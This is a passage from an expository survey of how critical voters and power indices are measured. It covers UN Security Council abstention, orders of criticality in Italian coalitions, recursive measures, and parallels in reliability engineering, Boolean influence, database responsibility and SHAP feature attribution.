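People who disagreed about random voting mostly agreed on what makes a member critical. Their definition allows each voter only a yes or no vote and covers only what one voter could change alone. But real voters often abstain, and many coalitions have enough votes to spare that they would still win if any one member left.

### The Security Council's third option

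A United Nations Security Council resolution on a substantive matter passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members votes against it. A permanent member that abstains therefore neither blocks the resolution nor helps it reach nine votes. The table shows the result when no other permanent member votes against the resolution.

| Yes votes from the other 14 members | Permanent member votes yes | Abstains | Votes no |
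|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | fails | fails | fails |
| exactly 8 | passes | fails | fails |
| 9 or more | passes | passes | fails |

Abstaining has the same effect as voting no in the second row and voting yes in the third. For the ten other members, it always has the same effect as voting no.

Most writers on voting power misstated the UN Security Council's rule, saying that all five permanent members and at least four others must vote yes. Edward Bolger pointed out in 1993 that this mistake was common. Felsenthal and Machover, who noticed it in 1996, found that almost everyone had made it, including Shapley, and that the literature also misstated the rules of the US Congress.

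The mistake makes a large difference. Under the misdescribed rule, if members vote yes or no at random, a permanent member is critical with probability 0.052 and any other member with probability 0.005, a ratio of ten to one. Under the real rule, if each member is equally likely to vote yes, abstain or vote no, the probability of being able to change the result by switching between yes and no is 0.023 for a permanent member and 0.011 for any other member, a ratio of two to one. The second ratio rises towards ten to one as abstentions become rare.

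Felsenthal and Machover partly blame cooperative game theory, which does not allow for abstention as a rational choice. In *Response to Braham and Steffen*, Machover contrasts this with the rest of social choice theory, where indifference between two options is normal. Banzhaf had at least raised the question of abstention in 1965, but dismissed it in a footnote.

### Which change of vote counts

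With three choices, a voter can be critical between yes and abstaining, between abstaining and no, or between yes and no. Suppose the association in the running example [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] counts only the votes cast, and a proposal passes if it has some yes votes and at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. When everyone votes, this rule gives the original game. For each player, the other three can vote in 27 ways, and the table shows how many of these make each change of that player's vote affect the result.

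| Player | Yes or abstain | Abstain or no | Yes or no | Share of the 27 (yes or no) | Original measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 20 | 0.741 | 0.625 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0.519 | 0.375 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.222 | 0.125 |

The third column of counts is the sum of the first two because, as a player's support rises from no to abstention to yes, the result can change at only one of the two steps.

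A can still stop any proposal by voting no, but in 11 of the 27 arrangements a proposal passes while A abstains.

With abstention, cases of leaving and joining no longer match one to one. A proposal passes in 31 of the 81 possible divisions, and A could defeat it in all 31 by supporting it less. But A could turn a failing proposal into a passing one in only 29 divisions by supporting it more. The counts can differ because, for example, when a proposal passes if A votes yes or abstains but fails if A votes no, A can defeat it from two positions but make it pass from only one.

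Felsenthal and Machover classify rules by the number of choices each voter has and the number of possible outcomes. Ordinary simple games are type (2, 2), and rules that add abstention are type (3, 2). In 1973 Peter Fishburn briefly discussed one class of rules with three choices and three outcomes, counting a tie as an outcome. From 1983 Bolger studied rules of any size whose choices have no natural order, such as votes for competing candidates, and extended both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik index to them. Felsenthal and Machover studied type (3, 2) rules with ordered choices in the 1990s without knowing of his work.

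Josep Freixas and William Zwicker later worked out what a weighted rule should mean when voters have several levels of approval. Each voter needs a separate weight for each level. The Security Council then becomes a weighted rule with a quota of 9:

- Every yes counts 1 and every abstention counts 0.
- A no counts 0 from a non-permanent member and −6 from a permanent one.

A no vote from one permanent member always blocks a proposal, because the other fourteen members can contribute at most 14, and 14 − 6 is only 8.

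A dummy still scores zero under any of these comparisons, since changing its vote never changes the outcome. It is harder to say whether a measure respects the weights, because a voter no longer has a single weight. In the Security Council, moving from abstention to yes adds 1 to the total for every member. But if the three choices are equally likely, this move changes the outcome with probability 0.015 for a permanent member and 0.011 for any other. The probability is higher for a permanent member because only four other members could veto the resolution, compared with five for a non-permanent member.

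### How many others must leave

Italian governments of the 1980s are an example of coalitions with votes to spare. *Orders of Criticality in Voting Games* (Dall'Aglio, Fragnelli and Moretti, 2016) recounts that these governments had five parties and that for some years only the Christian Democrats were critical. The other four still received ministries, and in 1981 the leader of the small Republican Party became prime minister.

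The three researchers suggest that a party that isn't critical can still be useful to the one that is. If the non-critical party left, some of the other small parties would become critical. They could then bring the government down, and the largest party would have to share its power with them.

They measure this by an order of criticality. A member i of a winning coalition M is critical of order k if k − 1 is the smallest number of other members whose departure leaves a coalition that wins with i but loses without i. An ordinary critical member has order 1.

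In ABCD, A has order 1. B is not critical there, but becomes so once C leaves, because A, B and D have 6 votes and A and D have only 4. B therefore has order 2. C and D also have order 2, although only B's departure can make either of them critical. At order 2, if one member's departure makes another critical, the reverse is also true, because the coalition still wins after losing either one, but not both.

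Orders can also skip numbers. In [51; 44, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3], the coalition of all seven has 11 votes to spare, so it can lose three small members but not four. The largest member has order 1, each small member has order 4, and nobody has order 2 or 3. Some members have no order. In ABC, for example, C's vote is surplus, and no departure can make it necessary while leaving the coalition winning.

The Italian Senate of 1979–1983 had the same structure as the running example, with one extra small party. A coalition needed 162 votes to win. The Christian Democrats had 145, the Socialists 32, and three small parties 9, 6 and 2. The Christian Democrats could win with the Socialists or with all three small parties. In 1983 the Socialists threatened to leave unless their leader, Bettino Craxi, became prime minister, and the Christian Democrats gave in.

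Dall'Aglio and colleagues suggest that the Socialists' high second-order value, 3/16, may have made the threat credible. But that figure counts the five-party coalition three times, once for each small party whose departure would make the Socialists critical. If each coalition counts once, the Socialists' value is 1/16, the same as each small party's. The ordinary measure explains the Socialists' success better, since it gives them 7/16 and each small party 1/16.

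They also propose a stricter test, under which a member's threat to leave is credible only if the member could win with people outside the coalition. In the running example, A passes this test in AB because A could win with C and D. B fails it because B can't win with C and D, even though AB would lose without B.

In a later paper, Dall'Aglio, Fragnelli and Moretti (2018), in *Indices of criticality in simple games*, combine the orders into one number. They calculate the chance that a player is critical of each order, divide the chance for order h by h, add the results, and divide the total by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. With the Banzhaf weighting, B's value in the running example is

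(3/8 + 1/2 × 1/8) ÷ 25/12 = 0.21.

A gets 0.30, and C and D get 0.09 each.

Unlike the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, this index distinguishes unanimity from a rule that lets any one member pass a proposal. With two members, each gets 1/3 under unanimity. If either can pass a proposal alone, each is also critical of order 2 when both vote yes, and each gets 1/2.

Dummies get zero, and the combined index ranks players in a weighted game consistently with the classical indices. Rankings by the separate orders don't have to follow the weights. In the running example, A is never critical of order 2 in a winning coalition, while C sometimes is. A defect of the combined index is that adding a dummy increases n and lowers everyone else's value, although their position hasn't changed. In the example, A would fall from 0.30 to 0.27.

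### What a group could change

*Groups Can Make a Difference* (2008), by the philosopher Claus Beisbart, starts from an example of George Wilmers's. Five people decide by simple majority, but divisions of three against two never occur, and the other twelve divisions are equally likely. No one is ever critical, so everyone's measured power is zero. Machover had discussed the example the year before and thought it absurd to conclude that all five are powerless.

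Beisbart asks how large a group a voter would need to change the result. A group is critical in a division if the result depends on how its members vote. A voter's rank is the size of the smallest critical group that includes the voter. In Wilmers's example, every voter has rank 2 with probability 2/3 and rank 3 with probability 1/3.

These ranks can distinguish between voters and rules that ordinary criticality treats as equal. Suppose five people stand in a line from least to most liberal, and anyone more liberal than a yes voter also votes yes. If the distribution of votes is symmetric, the second person is critical no more often than the first, but has more power on Beisbart's measure because a group of two is more often enough. Rules can differ in the same way. If four players win when they include both 1 and 2 or both 3 and 4, each player's Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 3/8, the same as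 under a rule that requires any three of the four. But a voter sometimes needs a group of three under the three-of-four rule, and never does when either pair can win.

The drawback is that a voter can get a rank from a group that would be critical without them. In ABC, A alone is critical, so the group of A and C is critical too, and C has rank 2 despite contributing nothing. For the same reason, every dummy has some rank in every division.

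Beisbart considered but rejected a requirement that the voter be essential to the group. Suppose everyone in the running example votes no. A and B could pass the proposal together, and B is essential to that group. If B had already voted yes, A alone could pass it, and B would no longer be essential. Under this requirement, whether B counts would depend on B's own vote, but Beisbart thinks power should depend only on the opportunity that other people's votes leave the voter.

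Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2025), in *With a little help from my friends*, instead require everyone in the group to be essential. For winning coalitions, this gives the order of criticality defined above. They extend it to losing coalitions based on how many outsiders must join before a player's arrival changes the result. When everyone votes no, A and B have order 2, while C and D have order 3 because each needs both A and the other to join first.

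The table applies both definitions to the 16 divisions of the running example. The last row is for a dummy added to the game, with its counts halved because adding it doubles the number of divisions to 32.

| Player | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | No order | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
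| D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Added dummy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 3 |

Beisbart counts one voter as at least as powerful as another if, for every group size, the first is at least as likely to be critical in a group of that size or smaller. By this comparison, A still comes first here and the dummy still comes last. With other probabilities, the comparison may not rank one voter above another. Suppose the only possible divisions are the one in which everyone votes no and the one in which A, C and D vote yes. C is then sometimes critical alone and B never is, but C sometimes needs a group of three and B never needs more than two. Neither has more power overall, even though B has twice C's weight.

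Aleandri and Dall'Aglio also prove that their version, which requires essential members, never penalises a player for a rule change that improves the player's position, whatever the probabilities of the divisions. Suppose player 4 can pass a proposal alone, and players 1, 2 and 3 can pass one together. If the rule changes so that player 4 also needs players 1 and 2, player 1 should not lose power. Without this requirement, however, player 1's rank when everyone votes no worsens from 2 to 3, because joining player 4 is no longer enough to pass the proposal.

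They concede that their version fails Beisbart's opportunity test and offer a revised test, which checks whether the player is critical after the player's helpers have acted. A player has order k exactly when k − 1 helpers, and no fewer, are enough to make the player critical. The revised test therefore almost restates their definition, so passing it adds little support. The choice still depends on whether power should include opportunities to join a group that doesn't need the player.

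The same distinction can describe relations between players. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2025) scores a pair 1 when a losing coalition needs both of them to win and −1 when either is enough. If all coalitions of the other players are equally likely, C and D average +1/4 in the running example, because A can win with both but not with only one. B and D average −1/4, because A and C can win with either B or D.

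### Three Italian parliaments

Aleandri and Dall'Aglio applied their orders to the Italian parliaments elected in 2013, 2018 and 2022. A coalition wins if it has a majority in both chambers.

In 2018 only four of the fourteen parties had any power. The Five Star Movement could win with any one of the League, the Democratic Party and Forza Italia, and those three could win together without it. This is the game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] with ten dummies added. The Five Star Movement has a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 3/4 and each of the other three has 1/4. Brothers of Italy had 32 deputies and 18 senators but was a dummy at every order of criticality. All three governments of that parliament included the Five Star Movement, which is consistent with its high measure, but three governments are too few to test this well.

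The other two parliaments had no dummies. All 15 parties in 2013 and all 14 in 2022, including those with a single seat, were critical of some order in some coalition. Adding up a party's chances of being critical over all orders gave nearly the same total for the largest parties and the smallest. The total is a poor measure of power because it counts a party that needs several partners as much as one that can change the result alone.

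The values for individual orders don't follow party size either. In 2022 the highest third-order value belonged to Azione–Italia Viva with the Shapley–Shubik weighting and to Forza Italia with the Banzhaf weighting, and neither was among the four largest parties in the lower house. In the cumulative figures, however, a party with more seats than another in both chambers is at least as likely to be critical of order k or lower, for every k.

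### Credit for votes that were not needed

Orders and ranks measure how far a voter is from being critical. Arash Abizadeh and Adrian Vetta argue instead that a voter can exercise power over a result without being critical. Abizadeh, in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, compares this to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither shot was necessary for the death, but both assassins helped to cause it.

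*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) proposes a measure that gives voters partial credit when no single member can break a winning coalition. When three people with one vote each all vote yes under majority rule, none of them is critical. If one switched to no, the proposal would still pass by two to one, and both remaining yes voters would be critical. Any of the three could be the one who switches, so there are three alternative divisions. Each voter is critical in two of them and so scores 2/3 for the unanimous vote. If a voter isn't critical in an alternative division either, the calculation repeats from there.

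A random walk gives the same score. At each step, one member of the winning side switches, chosen at random from those whose switch would not change the result. The walk ends when every remaining member is critical, and a voter's score is their chance of remaining.

When all four players in the running example vote yes, B, C or D switches first, with equal probability. If B switches first, the walk ends at ACD. If C or D does, B becomes critical and the walk ends at AB. A therefore scores 1, B scores 2/3, and C and D score 1/3 each. When all four vote no, the same method gives A 7/12, B 5/12, and C and D 5/24 each. The recursive measure is the average score over all 16 divisions.

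| Player | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.745 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.484 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.211 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.211 |
| Added dummy | 0 | 0 |

Everyone except the dummy gains, and C and D gain the most in proportion. A dummy always scores zero because the walk never ends at a group that contains a dummy. Abizadeh and Vetta also prove that the measure satisfies dominance, which means that a player who can always replace another never has less power than that player. In a weighted game, a heavier player therefore never has less power than a lighter one.

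*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) adds five conditions on how a measure should treat vetoers. According to the paper, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four of them, the Shapley–Shubik index fails two and the recursive measure satisfies all five. The paper itself proposes the conditions, so the weight of these results depends on how convincing the conditions are. In 2021 Abizadeh and Vetta called the search for axioms that single out one measure a failure, because nobody had found a set in which each axiom was justified on its own. In the version published in 2024, they offer such a set for their own measure.

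### Causes that are not necessary

The two assassins are an example of what philosophers call causal overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient and none is necessary. The legal scholar Richard Wright dealt with such cases by asking whether a possible cause was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the result. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees built on this test in 2009 to define degrees of causation.

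In a vote, any winning coalition of yes voters is a sufficient set for the proposal to pass, and its critical members are the necessary elements of that set. So a yes vote helped to cause the result if the voter is critical in at least one such coalition. When A, B, C and D all vote yes, all four pass this test, since A and B are critical in AB, and C and D are critical in ACD, but C fails it when only A, B and C vote yes.

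The order of criticality and the recursive measure credit the same members of a winning coalition as this test does. A member has an order exactly when some departures would leave a winning coalition that needs that member. In the same cases, the random walk can end at a group that includes the member. The two measures differ only in how much credit they give. B and C both have order 2 in ABCD, but their recursive scores are 2/3 and 1/3. Beisbart's ranks do not match the test, because C still has rank 2 in ABC.

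Some philosophers would say that in an overdetermined vote only the group caused the result. Abizadeh and Vetta find it implausible that a group could cause something if none of its members contributed. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that every cause is an exercise of power. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, treat a voter's contribution to a particular result as a question of responsibility. "Responsibility" seems a more natural name than "power" for credit given after the vote to a voter who could not have changed the result alone.

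In Wilmers's example, five voters decide by simple majority, and the random walk always ends at three people, whichever side wins. The five scores therefore add up to 3 in every division, and the average voter's recursive measure is 3/5 regardless of how people vote. If all close divisions are excluded, a voter's chance of being critical falls from 3/8 to 0, but the average recursive measure stays at 3/5. The recursive measure avoids the conclusion that everyone is powerless, but its average is the same for a committee where single votes often decide the result as for one where they never do.

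### Is there power in numbers?

Abizadeh also uses partial credit to explain what is wrong with being in a permanent minority. He argues that even if each person has one vote, others are disposed to act with members of a permanent majority, which gives them more power than members of a permanent minority.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023) dispute this in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, using an electorate of 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters. In every referendum on white supremacy, all the white voters vote yes and all the black voters vote no. A white voter who votes yes gets partial credit for joining 2,000,000 others on the winning side. A black voter who switched to yes would join 2,000,001 others and get almost exactly the same credit. Either would get none by voting no. So with everyone else's vote held fixed, the two have virtually the same power.

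The majority member counts as more powerful only if one white voter's switch to no would mean that the other white voters had switched too. Ingham and Kolodny reject the possible defense that a different vote would have required a different social background, which would have changed the others' votes as well. They give the example of Jones, who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. If he hadn't prayed, the forecast would have been different and it probably wouldn't have rained, but this doesn't mean that Jones can make it rain.

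They also show that a minority member can have more power than a majority member when votes are less predictable. In a group of five, four people usually outvote the fifth, but sometimes the four split evenly and the fifth decides the result. If this happens often enough, the fifth has more expected power than some members of the majority, even when unnecessary votes receive partial credit.

Their argument does not affect Abizadeh and Vetta's mathematical results, but it undermines one of the main practical reasons for adopting the measure. Giving credit for unnecessary votes does not by itself explain why a permanent minority has less power. Ingham and Kolodny mention other possible grounds for the minority's complaint, including the harm that the majority's policies do and the fact that the majority as a group can always decide the result while the minority as a group never can.

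## The same element in reliability, Boolean functions and computer science

The definition of a critical voter applies to any set of elements with a yes-or-no property of its subsets, provided that adding elements to a subset never turns a yes into a no. Engineers and computer scientists have studied many such properties since the 1960s, often without knowing the work on voting, and they gave the critical elements new names.

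### Threshold gates and Chow parameters

A threshold gate is a circuit with several inputs, each on or off. Every input has a weight, and the output is on when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to at least a fixed threshold. If no weight is negative, the gate is a weighted game with the inputs as players and the threshold as the quota.

In 1961 the engineer C. K. Chow proved that n + 1 numbers identify a threshold gate with n inputs: the number of input patterns that turn the output on and, for each input, the number of those patterns in which that input is on. In a voting rule, these Chow parameters are ω, the number of winning coalitions, and ω_i, the number of winning coalitions that contain player i. Player i's swing count is 2ω_i − ω, so ω and the players' swing counts together also identify a weighted game.

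The running example [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] shows why. It has five winning coalitions. A belongs to all five, B to four, and C and D to three each, so their total weight is 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 + 3 + 3 = 29. Any other rule with the same parameters must also have five winning coalitions with a total weight of 29. But the example's winning coalitions are the five heaviest, since each weighs at least 5 and every other coalition weighs at most 4. Any other five would weigh less than 29 in total, so no other rule has these parameters.

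Swing counts alone do not determine a voting rule. If four people have one vote each, everyone has three swings whether a proposal needs two votes or three, although 11 coalitions win in the first case and 5 in the second. Chow's theorem does not extend to pairs of rules that both cannot be represented by weights. For example, one rule might let a coalition win if it contains both players 1 and 2 or both 3 and 4, and another if it contains both 1 and 3 or both 2 and 4. Both rules have seven winning coalitions and give each player three swings.

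### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers call a set of components a path set if the machine runs whenever they all work, and a cut set if the machine stops whenever they all fail. These are the winning and blocking coalitions of a simple game. The running example describes a machine that runs when A and B work, or when A, C and D work. Its minimal path sets are AB and ACD, and its minimal cut sets are A, BC and BD.

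In 1968 Z. W. Birnbaum asked how important each component is when only the machine's design is known. He called a component essential if, given the states of the others, the machine works with it and fails without it. Engineers now usually call such a component "critical". The University of Oslo's *STK3405* course notes describe Birnbaum's structural importance as the fraction of the other components' states in which a component is critical. This is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, so the machine's components have importances of 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8.

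Birnbaum defined separate importances for making a failed machine work and for making a working machine fail, and showed that the two are always equal. Similarly, the number of losing coalitions a voter can make winning by joining equals the number of winning coalitions the voter can make losing by leaving. Each of Birnbaum's two importances is half the total importance, and this half is the quantity Penrose defined as power in 1946.

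If engineers also know each component's reliability, and the components fail independently, a component's importance is its actual chance of being critical. This chance equals the rate at which the machine's reliability rises as that component's reliability improves. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, calculate it for three components with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96.

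| Component's reliability | Importance if all three must work | Importance if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9504 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0.9120 | 0.0020 |
| 0.96 | 0.9405 | 0.0005 |

When all three components must work, the least reliable one is the most important, because the other two are the most likely to be working. When any one is enough, the most reliable one is the most important, because it is critical only if the other two have failed, and they are the most likely to fail.

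### Barlow–Proschan importance

Barlow and Proschan (1975), in *Importance of system components and fault tree events*, proposed measuring a component's importance by the probability that its failure is the one that stops the machine. They said this measure had desirable properties that Birnbaum's lacked. The components' values add up to one, and the measure does not depend on choosing a moment at which to inspect the machine, as Birnbaum's does when reliabilities are known.

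Suppose the components' lifetimes are independent and have the same distribution, and failed components are not repaired. All n! orders of failure are then equally likely. If the running example's components fail in the order D, B, A, C, the machine keeps working after D fails but stops when B fails. In the reverse order, C, A, B, D, player B is the pivot. Reversing any order of failure gives an order of arrival whose pivot is the component that stopped the machine, so Barlow–Proschan importance equals the Shapley–Shubik index. The four components have values of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

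Both measures can be calculated from critical path vectors. A path vector lists the state of every component in a case where the machine works, with 1 for working and 0 for failed. It is critical for a component if that component works and the machine would fail without it. The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) is critical for B and corresponds to the swing AB. Birnbaum importance gives all of a component's critical path vectors the same weight, while Barlow–Proschan importance weights them by size, as the Shapley–Shubik formula does with swings. One sentence in Szajowski and Średnicka's paper incorrectly matches Birnbaum with Shapley and Shubik, and Barlow and Proschan with Banzhaf, but the paper's appendix has the correct pairs.

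In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) wrote that apparently nobody had noticed the connection between reliability measures and games before, although the work on games was up to twenty years older. They also included Chow's work on threshold functions in the same family. They thanked Robert Weber, probably the game theorist who studied general measures of this kind, for helpful discussions.

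The two measures can give different relative weights to the components of the same design. In a bridge circuit, two parallel wires have two components each, and a fifth component links their midpoints. The link is critical only when the first component of one wire and the second component of the other are the only other components working. That happens in 2 of the 16 states of the other components, so the link's Birnbaum importance is 1/8, a third of the 3/8 for each of the others. Its Barlow–Proschan importance is 1/15, less than a third of the 7/30 for each of the others.

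### Unequal lifetimes, repairs and modules

Barlow–Proschan importance can differ from the Shapley–Shubik index when some components tend to fail sooner than others. Suppose a system needs all three of its components to work, and one has a constant failure rate twice that of each of the others. That component causes the breakdown with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, while the Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 for all three. Marichal and Mathonet (2011) extend the measure to components with dependent lifetimes in *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature*. They prove that it still equals the index if swapping components leaves the joint distribution of their lifetimes unchanged. The two are therefore still equal when the components share a cause of failure, such as heat, that affects them all in the same way.

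Repairs change the result even when the components are identical. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip consider a machine that needs either component 3 or both components 1 and 2. Each component is out of order for a fraction p of the time. In the long run, the shares of breakdowns that components 1, 2 and 3 cause are in the ratio

(1 − p) : (1 − p) : (2 − p).

If failures are rare, component 3 causes about half of the breakdowns. If components are almost always out of order, it causes nearly all breakdowns. At p = 1/2, the three components' shares of the breakdowns are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which is the Banzhaf index. Without repairs, the shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, which is the Shapley–Shubik index. In this setting, an engineer can choose between the two indices based on whether the components are repaired and how often they work.

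Engineers often build machines from modules, groups of components that act as a single part. By Birnbaum's measure, a component's importance to the machine is its importance to its module multiplied by the module's importance to the machine. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure satisfies this product condition, but the Shapley–Shubik index does not. By Barlow and Proschan's measure, a module's importance is the sum of its components' importances.

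The sum rule helps explain why the Shapley–Shubik index fails the product condition. Suppose a system works only when all three of its identical components work, and two of them form a module. The module then causes two-thirds of the breakdowns. Under the product condition, the module would be treated as one of two equal players and given 1/2, as if it lasted as long as a single component.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip also discuss a measure by J. B. Fussell that doesn't require a component to be critical. The measure is the chance, given that the machine has failed, that the component belongs to at least one minimal cut set whose members have all failed. Suppose each component in the running example works half the time. The machine then fails in 11 of the 16 states.

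| Component | Repairing it alone would restart the machine | It belongs to a failed minimal cut set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/11 | 8/11 |
| B | 3/11 | 6/11 |
| C | 1/11 | 4/11 |
| D | 1/11 | 4/11 |

The first column gives Coleman's power to initiate action. The second also counts failures to which a component contributed but which would have happened without it. Later philosophers treated unnecessary votes in much the same way. The difference is large here only because the components are so unreliable. Fussell designed his measure for safety systems, where two cut sets rarely fail together and the two columns would be almost the same.

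### Influence and the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem

Computer scientists came across critical elements again in the 1980s, when they studied how a group of computers can agree on a random bit even if some are faulty or hostile. Each computer supplies a bit, and a fixed rule combines the bits into one result. A hostile computer that sends its bit last can choose the result whenever that bit is critical. Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial looked for rules that make this unlikely, in a 1985 paper whose title mentions "Banzhaf values".

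In the study of Boolean functions, a variable is pivotal for a given input if changing the variable changes the output. Felsenthal and Machover call this "decisive". The variable's influence is the fraction of the 2^n inputs for which it is pivotal. In a simple game, this equals the corresponding player's Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that influence cannot be spread too thinly. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every function of n yes-or-no variables whose output is 1 with probability p, at least one variable has influence of at least

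c × p(1 − p) × (log n)/n.

A simpler argument shows that the influences add up to at least 4p(1 − p), so one of them must be at least 4p(1 − p)/n. The theorem improves this bound by a factor that grows with log n.

For voting, this means that as the electorate grows, no rule can keep every voter's chance of being critical below a fixed multiple of 1/n, unless the result is almost certain in advance. Simple majority is far above the limit, since each voter's chance falls only as 1/√n. Ben-Or and Linial had already found a rule that comes close to the limit. Voters are divided into small groups, called tribes, and a proposal passes if at least one tribe votes for it unanimously.

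With 709 tribes of ten people, a proposal passes almost exactly half the time under random voting. A voter is critical only if the other nine members of the tribe vote yes and no other tribe votes yes unanimously. The chance of this is about 1 in 1,020, compared with about 1 in 106 under simple majority with the same 7,090 voters. The chance in the tribes system is still about seven times 1/7,090.

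Small groups can still be powerful when each individual has little influence. Any tribe can pass a proposal with its own ten votes, and 709 people, one from each tribe, can block any proposal. Kahn, Kalai and Linial's result implies that similar groups exist under every monotone rule that gives both outcomes a reasonable chance when everyone votes at random. A group whose size is of the order of n/log n can make either outcome almost certain if everyone else votes at random, although it may need different members for each outcome. The group's share of the electorate shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. The theorem is of little use for a council of 15 or 27 members, because the constant matters more than the logarithm at that size.

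### Inconsistent statements and database answers

A set of statements is inconsistent if they cannot all be true. Adding another statement never removes the contradiction, so "inconsistent" can play the part of "winning". A statement is critical if removing it makes the rest consistent. For example:

- A: The alarm is silent.
- B: The alarm is ringing.
- C: There is smoke.
- D: If there is smoke, the alarm is ringing.

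In 2006, Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny began using the Shapley value to measure how much each formula contributes to the inconsistency of a knowledge base. With a yes-or-no test of inconsistency, this measure is the Shapley–Shubik index. Suppose the formulas are A, B, C and D, and A contradicts B and also contradicts C and D together. The minimal inconsistent sets are then AB and ACD, as in the running example, so the swing counts are again 5, 3, 1 and 1.

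A high value means that removing the statement is an effective way to restore consistency, not that the statement is false. Here, removing A alone restores consistency, while keeping A requires removing B and either C or D. But if the alarm really is silent, A is the one statement that should certainly stay.

Databases can have the same structure. Suppose a database contains four flights: Oslo to Copenhagen (A), Copenhagen to Rome (B), Copenhagen to Munich (C) and Munich to Rome (D). A user asks whether one can fly from Oslo to Rome. A set of flights "wins" if it makes the answer yes, and the minimal winning sets are once more AB and ACD. When all four flights are listed, only A is critical. Without B, for example, passengers can still go through Munich.

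Database researchers call a critical fact a counterfactual cause of the answer. They also define a fact's responsibility as 1/k, where k − 1 is the smallest number of other facts whose deletion can make it critical. This k is the order of criticality from the work on Italian governments. Flight A therefore has a responsibility of 1, and each of the other flights has 1/2. B has a different Shapley value from C and D, even though all three have the same responsibility.

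If nobody doubts the flight to Copenhagen, an analyst can keep A in every set and vary only B, C and D. The answer is then yes if B is present, or if C and D both are.

### Explaining a classifier

A simple classifier can have the same form. Suppose it outputs yes when x1 is true or when x2 and x3 are both true, and all three inputs (features) are true in the case to be explained. A set of features is winning if fixing them at their actual values guarantees that output, whatever values the other features take.

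| Winning set | Critical features |
|---|---|
| x1 | x1 |
| x1, x2 | x1 |
| x1, x3 | x1 |
| x2, x3 | x2, x3 |
| x1, x2, x3 | none |

The swing counts are 3, 1 and 1. Researchers in logic-based explanation call a minimal winning set an abductive explanation. The two here are x1 alone and x2 with x3. Testing only the release of a single feature from the full set would find neither, because no feature is critical there.

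The widely used method SHAP, published in 2017, applies the Shapley value to a different game. In a common version, the value of a set of features is the classifier's average output when those features are fixed and the others vary at random. If every combination is equally likely, the average is 5/8 with no features fixed, 3/4 with x2 or x3 fixed, and 1 with x1 or any two features fixed.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
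|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value of the average output | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

The values in the last row add up to 3/8, the difference between the actual output and the average of 5/8. The value for x1 is two and a half times that for x2, compared with four times under the Shapley–Shubik index.

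The two games can also differ on whether a feature matters at all. Suppose a classifier answers yes if x1 or x2 is true, and in the actual case x1 is true and x2 is false. Fixing x2 at false never helps to guarantee a yes, so x2 is a dummy in the first game. In the second game its Shapley value is −1/8, because learning that x2 is false makes a yes less likely when x1 is unknown. Marques-Silva and colleagues consider such discrepancies a serious limitation of the original SHAP scores. The negative value is reasonable as a measure of x2's effect on average output, but it is misleading if the user wants to know which features were enough to produce the answer.

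### One definition for every monotone property

*The Sets of Power*, a 2024 paper by Marques-Silva and colleagues, notes that researchers in all these fields had written their own definitions and replaces them with one. Any property of the subsets of a finite set defines a simple game if it is false for the empty set, true for the full set, and remains true when elements are added. Every such property therefore has critical elements, and the Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf and Deegan–Packel formulas apply unchanged.

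The proof is short, and the three researchers concede that some readers may find the observation obvious. They argue that it is still useful because people keep rediscovering the same ideas. They list ten other problems for which they knew of no importance measures, including inconsistent systems of linear inequalities, metabolic networks and the alignment of several genomes.

Their first example is a network of four points, in which 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to each other and 4 is connected only to 3. A set of points is dominating if every point outside it has a neighbour inside it. The minimal dominating sets are {3}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}. These match the minimal blocking coalitions of the running example, with 3 as A, 4 as B, and 1 and 2 as C and D. The Banzhaf index is therefore 0.5 for point 3, 0.3 for point 4 and 0.1 each for points 1 and 2.

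Point 4 has the fewest neighbours, so it ranks last by degree centrality, the count of neighbours that Abeltino and colleagues describe as the simplest measure of a point's importance in a network. Criticality ranks it higher, in second place, because only point 3 or point 4 itself can cover it.

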